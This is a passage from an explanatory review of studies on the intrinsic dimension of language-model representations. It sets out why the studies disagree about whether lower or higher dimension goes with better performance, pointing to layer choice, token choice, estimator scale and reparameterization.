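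A parallel study by Diego Doimo and colleagues, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), also used MMLU. According to Janapati and Ji, Doimo and colleagues also found that ID rises as the number of examples grows from zero to five, but found that fine-tuned models generally have a higher ID than prompted ones. The amount of fine-tuning could explain the two studies' different results. In Janapati and Ji's longer runs, ID kept rising after the first few epochs, so a model fine-tuned for longer might overtake the prompted one.

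### Explaining the opposite signs

The table lists what each comparison varied and where it measured ID.

| Study | What varies | Layer | Better results go with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni | Text collections | Highest ID in any layer | Lower ID |
| Domenichelli and colleagues | Passages | Early, middle and late | Lower ID, most clearly in the middle |
| Yin and colleagues | Answers of one model | Just after the peak | Lower ID |
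| Cheng, Doimo and colleagues | Models and text collections | Highest ID in any layer | Higher ID, weakly |
| *Geometry of Decision Making* | Llama models | Last | Lower ID |
| Yin and colleagues | Checkpoints, many tasks | Middle | Higher ID |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Checkpoints, one task | Last | Lower ID |
| Janapati and Ji | Checkpoints, one task | Average of all | No consistent relation |

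All three comparisons of different inputs to one model have the same sign, but the comparisons of models and checkpoints conflict. The two results that favour a higher ID come from the middle of the network, and the two that favour a lower ID come from the last layer. The choice of layer is therefore the most promising explanation for the conflict, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and choice of tokens.

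Domenichelli and colleagues tested how the correlation between ID and perplexity across inputs depends on the layer. In Pythia and Qwen, the correlation was positive at all three depths, and only its strength varied. The equivalent test across models would correlate ID with performance separately at each layer.

The choice of token may matter too. Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues, working mainly on image and protein models, had earlier found that meaning emerges where ID is low. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* also reports that in Image GPT, which generates pictures, images of the same category become neighbours in the middle layers, where ID reaches its minimum. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues note that Valeriani's group averaged the tokens of each input instead of taking the last one, and looked for meaning in nearest neighbours instead of training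 a classifier. They suggest that these differences partly explain why the results differ, but they did not repeat their own analysis with averaged tokens.

The evidence is mixed on whether these results depend on scale, meaning the number of neighbours used to estimate intrinsic dimension. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues halved and doubled this number, and the curves across layers kept their shape, but they did not report whether the correlations with surprisal also held. Janapati and Ji compared TwoNN with the MLE estimator at K = 50 over all their experiments and found a correlation of 0.7, so the two estimates share only about half of their variation. Yin and colleagues detected wrong answers best when the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole data set, at which point the estimate is barely local.

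Even if everyone agreed on layer, token and scale, the estimated ID could still depend on the coordinate system in which a model happens to store its activations. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose one multiplies the last hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix *A*, and the output weights by the inverse of *A*. Every prediction stays the same, and so does the true ID. But if *A* stretches some directions more than others, the estimated ID can change, as it did for the thin rectangle. Two language models with identical loss on every text could therefore have different estimated IDs, and so could two image classifiers with identical test error.
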